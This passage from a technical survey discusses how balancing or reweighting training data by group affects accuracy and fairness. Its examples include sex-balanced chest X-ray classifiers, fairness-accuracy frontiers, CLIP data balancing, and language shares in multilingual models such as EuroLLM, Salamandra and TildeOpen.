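The best-known evidence for balancing by sex comes from chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases, using public collections of 112,120 and 224,316 images. They raised women's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, keeping the size of the training set fixed and giving both sexes the same number of cases of each disease. Over 20 random splits, networks trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Results for a sex were also significantly worse when it made up a quarter of the examples than when it made up half. Training on equal shares worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone.

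Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, studied the same two collections and found that imbalance was not the only cause of the gap between the sexes. Anatomy was another possible cause, because breast tissue can hide part of the lungs and make women's X-rays harder to read even for radiologists, according to the review *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024). Weng and colleagues concluded that quirks of the datasets mattered more than anatomy. Alloula and colleagues report that in some cases, both in this study and in one by Čevora and colleagues on outlining abdominal organs in scans, results for women stayed the same or got worse as women's share of the training data rose.

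These findings conflict less than they seem. Larrazabal and colleagues asked whether a model performs better on each sex when it trains on more examples of that sex, while Weng and colleagues asked what causes the performance gap between the sexes. Training on more data from women can improve performance on women and still leave a gap. Larrazabal and colleagues also stress statistical significance, but with 20 splits and large test sets, even a small difference can be significant.

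The models' earlier training also differed. Larrazabal and colleagues started with models trained only on everyday photographs, so at a 0% share of women, the models had no X-rays of women to learn from. Alloula and colleagues found a slope of 0.004 for sex in an X-ray model that had already learned from 33,237 X-rays, about half of them of women. In their experiments, slopes were on average about twice as steep when one group supplied less than a tenth of the new examples. A quota probably matters most when it supplies a model's first examples from a group.

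The effect of balancing photographs of faces depends largely on what the developer balances. Few of the blond people in the celebrity photographs are men, so a model can learn to use sex to predict hair colour and then misclassify the hair colour of blond men. Balancing the combinations of sex and hair colour removes that correlation. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy followed the balance of the held-back examples on datasets that included these photographs. They also cite a 2022 study by Idrissi and colleagues as evidence that simple balancing performs nearly as well as more elaborate methods.

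Larrazabal and colleagues gave men and women equal numbers of cases of each disease, so a patient's sex gave no clue to the diagnosis in their training data. The case for balancing is strongest when a trait is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not among the people the model serves. When the training data has no such correlation, the benefit depends on how much the task differs between groups. The improvements made by face-recognition companies in response to the 2018 audit are weaker evidence for balancing, because the companies added data as well as changing the mix, and the extra data alone could explain much of the improvement.

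## The accuracy cost of favouring a group

When a higher effective share for one group does change a model, other groups often get worse predictions. The *accuracy cost* is the resulting rise in aggregate error for a stated target population:

accuracy cost = aggregate error with the new weights − aggregate error with the old weights

Favouring a group can lower or raise overall accuracy, depending on the population served. For example, switching from model 1 to model 2 lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points if 10% of the people served belong to group B, but raises it by 2.5 points if half of them do.

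### One number for two groups

Conflict between groups is easiest to see in a model that outputs a single number for everybody. Suppose the ideal output is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. If B has an effective share of w, training settles on the output w. A's loss is then w² and B's is (1 − w)². For a target population in which B's share is t:

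aggregate loss = (1 − t) × w² + t × (1 − w)² = (w − t)² + t(1 − t)

| Effective share of B | Loss on A | Loss on B | Aggregate loss, shares 90/10 | Aggregate loss, shares 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raising B's effective share from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts B's loss from 0.81 to 0.25 and raises A's from 0.01 to 0.25. In the 90/10 population, aggregate loss rises by 0.16, from 0.09 to 0.25. In the evenly divided population, it falls by 0.16. If B made up 30% of the population, the change would leave aggregate loss the same.

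Overall loss rises with the square of the distance between w and t, so small moves away from t add little. In the 90/10 population, raising w from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.01 to overall loss and lowers B's loss by 0.17. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.12 and lowers B's loss by 0.24.

As in the earlier formula for recovery times, a group-specific term can remove the t(1 − t) part, which changing the weights cannot do. If the model can output m for members of A and m + c for members of B, training gives m = 0 and c = 1. Both losses are then zero under any positive weights, so favouring B does not reduce accuracy for A.

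Developers cannot always add such a term, since they may not know who belongs to which group or may not be allowed to use that information. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies models that must apply the same formula to everyone. It gives lending as an example, because people commonly read US credit law as ruling out separate models for different groups.

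### Fewer examples, limited capacity and noisy labels

Favouring B can reduce accuracy even when the ideal predictions for both groups are the same. If the total number of examples is fixed, a quota for B means fewer examples from A. In the 90/10 scaling example, giving the groups equal shares raised aggregate error by about 12% for this reason alone. Loss weights keep all of A's examples but reduce the effective sample size, which makes the whole model noisier.

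Fallah and colleagues' theory supports collecting similar amounts of data from groups whose outcomes depend on personal characteristics in very different ways, even if the developer cares more about one group. This applies when the developer has no other source of information about how those characteristics are distributed.

Limited model capacity can also lower accuracy. A model may have all the information it needs to treat two groups differently but too few parameters to learn both patterns well. This limit also affects language models that serve many languages. One remedy is a mixture of experts, in which several small networks each make a prediction and a gate sets how much each one counts for a given input. In *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*, Hwang (2026) tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict whether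 a face was labelled "attractive". The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over the two labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 79.6% | 27.8 points |
| Four experts | 81.0% | 13.3 points |
| Four experts, with weights | 79.6% | 4.2 points |
| Four experts, with weights and a penalty on uneven use of experts | 80.0% | 4.1 points |

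The weights, which made rare combinations of sex and label count more, lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the unweighted experts but did not lower it compared with the plain network. Extra capacity seems to have made up for the accuracy lost in narrowing the gap, although Hwang re-implemented only the version with experts, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. Experts alone did not always help. When the groups were young and older people, they widened the gap from 16.8 to 22.4 points. Across two labels and two ways of dividing people, the full method lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 4.0 points compared with unweighted experts.

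Noisy labels can both cause a loss of accuracy and distort its measurement. If group B's labels contain many random mistakes, a larger weight on B makes the model fit more of them. If the mistakes run in one direction, the test set is wrong too. For example, if a hospital records only eight of every ten true cases in group B, a model that finds all ten will appear to have raised two false alarms.

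In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) give postpartum depression as a possible real example. Women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for it, so records may undercount their cases. Raising their predicted risk could then make a model more accurate in reality but less accurate when tested against those records. Asiaee and Aryan cite a stronger result from Blum and Stangl (2020), who proved that for certain kinds of biased labels, requiring the model to detect true cases equally often in both groups during training recovers the best classifier for the true outcomes.

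### Moving along the frontier and moving off it

In the shared-number example, every output between 0 and 1 is on the frontier, so the developer can serve B better only by serving A worse. An output of 1.2 is not on the frontier, because an output of 1 would be better for both groups.

Changing the weights moves a model along the frontier only if training finds the best possible model for each set of weights. With limited data it usually doesn't, so the model falls short of the frontier. A measured loss of accuracy can therefore include both a real trade-off between groups and avoidable error. More data or better training can remove the avoidable error, and the improvement may be large enough to serve B better without harming A.

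Fallah and colleagues define the waste as the difference between the trained model's weighted error and the lowest weighted error possible with the same weights. They show that it can be divided very unevenly between groups. In the shared-number example, suppose a developer wants to weight the groups equally. The best output is then 0.5, but limited data lead the model to output 0.55. The equally weighted loss barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.2525, but A's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.3025, while B's falls to 0.2025. The model has moved along the frontier to a point that favours B more than the developer intended. A model with many parameters can move along the frontier in this way and also end up off it.

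Economists have developed ways to check an existing algorithm. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) describes a statistical test of whether another permissible algorithm would be more accurate for every group and have a smaller gap between groups, by margins the tester chooses. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimate the frontier from data, along with an algorithm's distance from the fairest point on it. If such a test shows that a better algorithm exists, the developer can no longer defend a high error on B as necessary for accuracy on A.

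### When equal errors cost both groups

These tests use a broader definition of the frontier from *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It has three aims, which are a low error on A, a low error on B and a small gap between those errors. A model is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other model does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. This frontier can include a model that has a higher error for both groups than some alternative, provided its gap is smaller.

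Whether making errors more equal can justify a higher error for both groups depends on the inputs, meaning the information the model receives about each person. Inputs are *group-balanced* if each group has the lower error under the model that is best for it. In the shared-number example, group A has the lower error at an output of 0, and group B has it at an output of 1. The errors are equal at 0.5, so a developer who wants equal errors only has to trade one group's accuracy for the other's. Liang and colleagues prove that with group-balanced inputs, nobody who values accuracy and equality should accept a higher error for both groups.

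Inputs are *group-skewed* if one group does better even under the model that is best for the other. This can happen when a hospital keeps more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones. In an example from the paper, a yes-or-no score is wrong for 25% of one group and 33% of the other, and following it is the best rule for both. If the score is the only input, the model can equalise the error rates only by ignoring it, which raises both to 50%. Equality here is worse than levelling down because it harms both groups.

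Including each person's group as an input to the model removes the conflict between the groups, as the group-specific term did. Both groups can then reach their lowest achievable error at the same time. A gap in error may remain, but the only way to narrow it further is to raise the error of the better-served group.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much conflict there is in two health datasets. One contained 48,784 patients, and the task was to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year. A model fitted only to Black patients misclassified 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of white patients. A model fitted only to white patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of white patients. Using the first model instead of the second lowers the error rate for Black patients by 0.7 percentage points and raises it for white patients by 0.1. Based on these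 rounded figures, it also lowers overall error in any population that is more than one eighth Black.

White patients had the lower error under both models, so the inputs are group-skewed. Most of the gap would remain whichever group the developer favoured, and closing it would require worse predictions. For comparison, predicting low need for everybody would be wrong for only 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients.

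The other dataset had 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, and the task was to predict whether they would return to hospital. Models fitted to women and models fitted to men both had errors of about 39% on each sex, so favouring either sex would have barely changed the error for women or men. In both datasets, allowing separate linear models for each group did little for a developer who cared only about aggregate error or only about the gap between groups.

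### Fairness measured against the wrong baseline

Researchers often compare a fairness method with ordinary training and report the difference in accuracy as the cost of fairness. Asiaee and Aryan argue that this comparison can mislead if the ordinary model learned from the wrong mix of groups. In the shared-number example, suppose B makes up 10% of the training data and half of the target population. Ordinary training gives an output of 0.1 and an aggregate loss of 0.41. A fairness method that pulls the output up to 0.4 has a loss of 0.26, so it seems to improve accuracy. But weighting the data to match the target population would give an output of 0.5 and a loss of 0.25, which is 0.01 lower than the fairness method's loss.

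They break the observed difference into three parts, all measured on the target population:

fair model's error − baseline's error = estimation gap + price of fairness − baseline's excess error

- The estimation gap is how much worse the fair model does than the best model that meets the fairness condition.
- The price of fairness is how much the condition raises the lowest achievable error.
- The baseline's excess error is how far the baseline is above the lowest achievable error without the condition.

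Better data or training can reduce the estimation gap and the excess error, but not the price of fairness. A poor baseline has a large excess error, so a fair model compared with it appears to lose little or no accuracy.

Asiaee and Aryan say that an uncorrected baseline can also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost to fairness. In their formula, however, a poor baseline can only lower the apparent loss, because its excess error cannot be negative. Two related mistakes can raise it. The fairness method may itself have learned from the wrong mix, which widens the estimation gap, or the researchers may test both models on the wrong population, which can make a gain in accuracy look like a loss.

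As a remedy, they propose correcting the weights before adding a fairness condition, using the shrinkage compromise between training share and target share. They tried this on the Adult income data and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. The fairness condition was demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups. The target population was balanced, and the table shows accuracy when women (Adult) or Black defendants (COMPAS) made up 30% of the training data.

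| Training | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 66.1% |
| Ordinary, with demographic parity | 78.8% | 62.3% |
| Shrinkage weights | 83.1% | 66.6% |
| Shrinkage weights, with demographic parity | 78.6% | 62.1% |

Demographic parity appears to lower accuracy by 4.1 points on Adult and 3.8 on COMPAS when the baseline is ordinary training, and by 4.5 points on both when the baseline uses corrected weights. The mistaken baseline therefore understated the loss in these tests, but still showed one. Correcting the weights also helped slightly on its own. When women made up 10% of the Adult training data, it raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1% and narrowed the gap in positive predictions from 9.8 to 8.2 points.

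In a separate demonstration with 1,000 training examples from Adult, of which 5% were women, the fairness method appeared to improve accuracy. It scored 76.2%, 1.4 points above ordinary training at 74.8%. Shrinkage weights scored 77.5%, so against that baseline the fairness method lost 1.3 points. However, ordinary training scored 82.3% in another of the paper's experiments, with the same number of examples and only 1% women. It is hard to see why a less extreme imbalance would produce a much lower score. The argument about baselines is mathematically sound, but this demonstration is weak evidence that the problem is large in practice.

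### A cost that overall accuracy hides

Aggregate error can also stay the same while a group loses something important. Ionescu and colleagues studied a common method that gives a weight to each combination of group and outcome:

weight = (group's share of the data × outcome's share of the data) ÷ (share of the data with both)

Suppose group A makes up 20% of patients and 13.5% of its members have a disease, compared with 10% of group B, so 10.7% of all patients are ill. The formula gives each ill patient in A a weight of 0.107 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.79 and each healthy one a weight of about 1.03. A's effective share stays at 20%, but the weighted disease rate becomes 10.7% in both groups. A model trained with these weights therefore underestimates the risk in A. The smaller group usually gets the bigger adjustment because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate.

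Ionescu and colleagues repeated this simulation 3,000 times. With logistic regression, the share of ill patients in A that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the higher miss rate in A. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, both with logistic regression and with the five other types of classifier they tried.

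With logistic regression, the weighted model flagged 154 fewer people for every 10,000 members of A. Of these, 82 were ill and the other 72 would have been false alarms. Group A therefore had only about ten more errors per 10,000 people, even though the model missed 82 more cases. If a missed case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the harm to A increased by the equivalent of 748 false alarms.

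The same weights help a minority in which the disease is less common. When 7% of A had the disease, the share of cases the model missed fell by 11.2 percentage points in A and rose by 2.0 in B. In a population of 10,000, about 16 fewer cases were missed in A and about 16 more in B. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the rates differ. The simulated labels were accurate, so lowering A's predicted risk when its true rate was higher did harm. If real records undercount one group's cases, the same adjustment could correct an error.

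These results also show that a developer needs to choose the loss function before measuring the drop in accuracy. Counting all mistakes equally may be reasonable for sorting photographs, but it is a poor measure for a screening test.

### Searching for cheaper weights

A formula for setting weights may not give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) compared three approaches on eleven datasets: equal weights, weights computed with the formula above, and weights found by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights. Over 50 generations, it repeatedly keeps the sets that give the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, then mixes and slightly alters them. Nine of the datasets were public, on subjects such as credit, crime and school results, and the other two came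 from screening for depression after childbirth.

All three approaches used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For each approach, the researchers trained 1,000 models on each of 20 random splits of the data. They scored each approach by its hypervolume. To calculate it, they plotted each model by its error and unfairness, then measured the area of the plot where both were higher than those of at least one model. A larger area means a better range of trade-offs.

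Evolved weights scored significantly higher than both computed weights and equal weights on ten of the eleven datasets when the aims were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when the aims were accuracy and similar rates of missed cases across groups. When predictive performance was measured by how well a model ranks people, instead of by accuracy, the numbers were seven datasets for demographic parity and five for missed cases. Across all the datasets, computed weights were not significantly better than equal weights on either measure of fairness.

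These scores don't show how much accuracy is lost for a given improvement in fairness. The comparison also favours the genetic algorithm, which tried many weightings while the other approaches only changed the random seed, because more varied models cover more of the plot. The researchers also picked the best trade-offs using the test data. They warn that a model can improve on demographic parity by giving every group worse outcomes. The more useful result for a developer is that weights computed with the standard formula may give no better trade-off than leaving the data unweighted.

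### Balancing captioned images

The largest of these experiments used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 models, each on a billion pairs of images and captions. They balanced the data by sampling it so that men and women appeared in the desired proportions and neither sex was more strongly linked to particular occupations. This removed about 10% of the pairs.

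Balancing made the models better at classifying images but worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The researchers traced both effects to the removal of images of people. Few images in standard classification tests show people, but more than 40% of those in COCO, a common retrieval test, do. Whether balancing raised or lowered accuracy therefore depended on the target population, here the mix of images in the test.

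Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training largely corrected a model's tendency to guess "man" or "woman" when an image gave no clue. Links between sex and occupation weakened gradually as more of the training used balanced data. A developer can therefore fix the guessing in an existing model with little extra training, but weakening the occupational links takes much more.

In a further experiment, the researchers used a newer type of model called SigLIP, trained it on ten billion examples, and first discarded pairs whose caption did not fit the image. Balancing then improved every measure of quality they reported:

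| Measure | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photos, with no labelled examples | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Classifying ImageNet photos, with ten labelled examples per class | 70.7% | 71.4% |
| Finding captions for COCO images | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| Finding COCO images for captions | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Finding captions for Flickr images | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Finding Flickr images for captions | 94.3% | 94.9% |
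| Largest gap between men and women for any occupation, FairFace photos | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |

The gap is the difference between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman when asked which of the two had a given occupation. It narrowed by about nine points but remained large. Quality rose by at most 1.1 points, and the figures come without margins of error. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say the accuracy loss disappeared because the data and the model were better. But they changed the model, the filtering and the amount of training together, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

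## Language shares in language models

For a language model, the groups can be the speakers of different languages, and the developer must choose how much of the training text to take from each language. If the total number of training tokens is fixed, every extra token in one language replaces a token in another. A language model is trained on most of its text only once, so these shares can continue to affect the model throughout training.

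Some languages have far more text available than others. The mC4 collection of web pages, which covers about a hundred languages, contains some 9.7 trillion characters of English, over 92,000 times as many as it has of Yoruba (Chung, Constant and colleagues, *UniMax*, 2023). A developer can easily find more English but may already have nearly all the Yoruba on the web. To raise a small language's share, the developer therefore has to repeat its text or use less text from the large languages.

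### Temperature sampling

The usual method is temperature sampling, which raises each language's share of the available text to a power between 0 and 1 and rescales the results:

training share of a language = (its share of the available text)^power ÷ (the sum of the same over all languages)

A power of 1 leaves the shares as they are, and a power of 0 makes them equal. Suppose one language has 1% of the text and a second has the other 99%. A power of 0.3 raises the first language's training share to about 20%, because 0.01^0.3 ≈ 0.251, 0.99^0.3 ≈ 0.997, and 0.251 ÷ (0.251 + 0.997) ≈ 0.20. Researchers usually state the temperature, which is 1 divided by the power. The last column of the table lists well-known multilingual models from 2019 to 2022 that, according to Chung and colleagues, used each setting.

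| Power | Temperature | Training share of a language with 1% of the text | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 3.9% | mBERT, XLM-E |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.1% | XLM |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 20.1% | XLM-R, mT5 |
| 0 | infinite | 50% | |

The formula has the same form as the one Blasi and colleagues used to weight languages by number of speakers, but it weights them by amount of text. Two languages with the same amount of text get equal shares even if one has a hundred times as many speakers.

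At a power of 0.3, the ratio of English to Yoruba in mC4 falls from 92,000 to about 31, so each character of Yoruba counts about 3,000 times as much as each character of English. This requires repeating the Yoruba text many times. With the power that mT5 used and a budget of a trillion tokens, training would go through the text in mC4's smallest languages more than 100 times.

### Limits on repetition

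A model learns less from a text each time it is repeated, and repetition can eventually make the model worse. Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tracked their loss on Yoruba text kept out of training. With heavy repetition, the smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one showed a little, and the largest clearly got worse on that text as training went on. In a longer run, the smallest model began to overfit too. A power used to set language shares can therefore work in a small trial but fail in the full-sized model.

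Repeating one group's data may also make the model less accurate for other groups. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier finding that repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times can harm a model as much as halving its size. Heavy repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise private information.

Their own method, UniMax, gives languages equal shares but caps the number of passes through any language's text:

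1. Sort the languages from the least text to the most.
2. Divide the remaining token budget by the number of remaining languages.
3. Give the smallest remaining language that amount, unless it would exceed the cap. In that case, give it only as many tokens as the cap allows.
4. Subtract those tokens from the budget and repeat for the next language.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 1,000 billion tokens, four languages and a cap of four passes over each language's data. An equal division would give each language 250 billion tokens. Language W has only 10 billion, so it gets 40 billion. Dividing the remaining 960 billion equally would give the other three 320 billion each, but X has only 50 billion and is capped at 200 billion. Y and Z share the remaining 760 billion.

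| Language | Available text (billion tokens) | Proportional share | Share at a power of 0.3 | Share under UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 0.2% | 8% (8.3 passes) | 4% (4 passes) |
| X | 50 | 0.9% | 13% (2.7 passes) | 20% (4 passes) |
| Y | 400 | 7% | 25% (0.6 passes) | 38% (0.95 passes) |
| Z | 5,000 | 92% | 53% (0.1 passes) | 38% (0.08 passes) |

UniMax gives the smallest and largest languages here less training data than temperature sampling does, and gives the two in between more. Chinese also gains in mC4, which has 70 times as much English as Chinese. With mT5's setting, a model trains on 3.4 times as much English as Chinese, while UniMax gives the two languages equal amounts as long as the cap permits. In the experiments, UniMax did better than temperature sampling on multilingual tests, and it continued to do better in larger models.

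In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) use a formula for how much repeated text is worth. For more than one pass:

value of the text = value of one pass × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ × (passes − 1))) ÷ λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If λ were 0.5, four passes would be worth about 2.6 times as much as one pass, and 100 passes only three times as much. The total value levels off but never falls, so the formula cannot represent overfitting, in which further repeats make the model worse.

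The best cap is still uncertain. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a model can tolerate much more repetition of a scarce source when the rest of its training text is varied than when it trains on that source alone. The other text seems to prevent overfitting. Repetition also matters for planning. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested formulas for predicting loss on two unfamiliar mixtures of 12 languages. A formula that accounted for repeats had a typical error of 0.026, compared with 0.102 for the best of four formulas adapted from earlier work.

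Neither a share nor a cap works as intended if documents are labelled with the wrong language, and for small languages the nominal training share can be far from the real one. Chung and colleagues cite an audit in which only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi, while 50% were in other languages and 10% were not language. They therefore dropped documents whose language was uncertain. This removed 6.1% of the whole collection, but 86% of the documents labelled as Welsh and 85% of those labelled as Sindhi.

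### Three European policies

Three groups of European developers have published enough about their language shares to compare. EuroLLM is a family of open models from a group of universities and companies, and covers the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. Its largest model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, according to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) give EuroLLM's approximate shares:

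- 50% English
- 27% German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese
- 14% Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Hindi
- 9% all other European languages together

EuroLLM's developers chose some of these shares by experiment. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) describes a trial for the second phase of training, run on a small model with English at 48%, 40% or 32.5%. The 40% mixture gave the freed share to code and mathematics, while the 32.5% mixture gave it to other languages. The developers chose the 32.5% mixture because it did better on two tests and only slightly worse on a third. They had averaged the scores over 11 EU languages, so the other 13 official EU languages, including Polish, Greek and Maltese, had no weight in the decision.

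Shares can change again after this stage. When the developers later trained the largest model to follow instructions, 60% of the examples were in English, 20% were in other languages, and 20% were code, mathematics and science.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built Salamandra, which covers 35 European languages, with priority for those of Spain. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers halved the amount of English and code and used the Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque text twice. English ended up with 41.7% of the words and Spanish with 16.6%. Catalan, Galician and Basque had so little text to begin with that, even after doubling, their shares were only 1.7%, 0.3% and 0.2%.

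It is unclear whether the developers halved the English text, because their table of languages lists half a pass for code but a full pass for English. Without any adjustments, English would have made up about 60% of the words if they did halve it and about 43% if they did not, in which case the policy hardly changed its share.

TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde, covers 34 European languages. Its developers wanted it to work equally well in all the languages they focused on, so they repeated text from small languages up to 2.5 times. Latvian rose from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion, and nine languages, including Estonian and Lithuanian, ended up with 26.1 billion each. The policy therefore resembles a quota with a cap on repetition. Repetition added only 116 billion tokens to the 1,884 billion available, and English still had 17 times as many tokens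 as Latvian.

The developers also varied the mixture during training. The first 7.5% of training and the last 25% drew evenly from the languages, while the 67.5% in between stayed closer to the natural proportions. (The even phases cannot have been exactly even, because Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, had only about 30 million tokens after repetition.)

| | EuroLLM | Salamandra | TildeOpen |
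|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| English | about 50% | 41.7% of words | about 20% of tokens |
| Latvian | part of the 9% | 0.09% of words | 1.1% of tokens |
| Catalan | part of the 9% | 1.7% of words | not covered |

Latvian's share is about 12 times as large in the Latvian model as in the Spanish one, while Catalan is missing from the Latvian model. Each developer favoured the languages it was set up to serve. The comparison is approximate because one column is in words and another is in tokens. Many models split text in small languages into more tokens, and the same sentence can take several times as many. This inflates the language's share of the tokens and makes the model more expensive to use in that language. Tilde and the Barcelona centre both tried to reduce the problem by giving small languages more weight when deciding how to split text.

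A language's share also doesn't show which of its speakers the model learned from. To keep out state propaganda, Tilde's developers removed about 5% of the Russian documents, using keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This reduced the weight given to people who write about those subjects in Russian, whatever their views.

### How well TildeOpen works

Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with three models of roughly similar size. ALIA-40B belongs to the Salamandra family, and Gemma 2 is a Google model. The first two tests in the table measure grammar and reading comprehension, and the other three measure knowledge. All scores are averages over languages.

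| Test | EuroLLM 22B | ALIA 40B | Gemma 2 27B | TildeOpen 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | 96.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| Questions about a given passage | 82.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% | 84.7% |
| School science questions, translated from English | 65.6% | 65.9% | 72.4% | 65.3% |
| Questions on many subjects, translated from English | 59.3% | 60.7% | 69.3% | 59.9% |
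| National exams in their original languages | 62.5% | 62.7% | 71.2% | 66.6% |

TildeOpen did best on grammar and reading but trailed Gemma 2 on all three knowledge tests, by 4.6 to 9.4 points. It also narrowly came last on the translated science questions. On the reading test, it was slightly behind Gemma 2 in English and EuroLLM in German, French and Spanish. The other models were trained on more text in all four languages.

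Professional editors also marked errors in texts that the models wrote in Latvian and Estonian. In Latvian, TildeOpen made less than one error per 100 words, compared with about three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Gemma 2. In Estonian, it made a little over half as many errors as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as Gemma 2. The samples were small, with two editors per language and about 2,100 to 4,000 words from each model.

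Bergmanis and colleagues credit TildeOpen's good results on grammar to their language sampling. The comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in size, filtering, how they split text and the amount of training. TildeOpen trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for EuroLLM and 6.7 trillion for ALIA. For the same reasons, TildeOpen's lower knowledge scores don't show how much giving English a smaller share reduces accuracy. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model twice, changing only the language shares.

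### The curse of multilinguality

Researchers have run controlled experiments to study the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a model of fixed size makes it worse at each of them. Limited capacity is one general cause of lower accuracy, but training on one language can also improve a model's performance in another, since it may learn facts and patterns that it can use in both.

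Longpre and colleagues measured both effects. ATLAS comprises 774 training runs, with models of between 10 million and 8 billion parameters, more than 400 training languages and 48 test languages. For the effect of adding languages, they fitted this formula:

loss on a language = floor + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^(−0.04) ÷ D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in the language itself. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The first fraction grows with K because the languages share the model's capacity, so a model with more languages needs more parameters. The second shrinks slightly with K because text in other languages partly replaces text in the language itself.

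A developer can use this to calculate how to add languages without raising the loss on any of them. If the number of languages rises by a factor of r, the first fraction stays the same when the number of parameters rises by a factor of r^(0.11/α), and the second stays the same when the tokens per language fall by a factor of r^(0.04/β). With the fitted constants, quadrupling the languages requires 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data. The table gives the results for other factors.

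| Languages | Parameters | Total data | Data per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.2 | × 1.7 | × 0.83 | × 2.0 |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | × 0.68 | × 3.8 |
| × 16 | × 2.0 | × 7.5 | × 0.47 | × 15 |

Quadrupling the number of languages took a measured 3.8 times the training compute. If languages neither helped nor competed with each other, it would take four times the compute, because the model would need four times the data and no extra parameters. Help and competition therefore roughly cancel out in training. But the resulting model has 1.4 times the parameters, so it takes more compute every time someone uses it.

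The formula assumes equal shares for all languages and ignores repetition. A developer who goes from 100 languages to 400 would need large amounts of text in 300 more languages, and many of those have very little. The result is more realistic for going from five languages to 20.

English speakers seem to lose the most from sharing a model. Longpre and colleagues measured how much more compute a multilingual model needs than a single-language model to reach the same loss, and the difference was largest for English. They suggest that English gains less from other languages than those languages gain from English. English was among the five most helpful partner languages for 19 of 30 languages.

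Help between languages is often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B barely predicted how much B helped A. Pairs that shared a script did better than others. The evidence on English is mixed. Chung and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 22 languages in which including English made models worse at the others overall.

### Two ways to add English

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested whether English crowds out other languages. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English in two ways:

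- With fixed total data, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so each extra token of English replaced one in another language.
- With fixed non-English data, every model trained on 90 billion tokens in other languages, and the researchers added English on top, up to a total of 225 billion.

When the total data was fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages stayed about the same until English reached roughly 40% of the text, then rose. At 60% English, only 40 billion tokens of other languages remained. When the non-English data was instead fixed at 90 billion tokens, the loss hardly changed even at 60% English. The model therefore became less accurate for speakers of other languages when it saw less of their text, but extra English did them little harm by itself.

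The first design applies to a developer with a fixed computing budget, for whom more English means less of everything else. The second applies to a developer who has already used all the good text in other languages and has enough computing power to keep training. In that case, leaving out English would not make the model better for speakers of other languages. But the largest run in the second design used 2.5 times as much text as a run without English, so its result doesn't show that a high share of English is harmless on a fixed budget.

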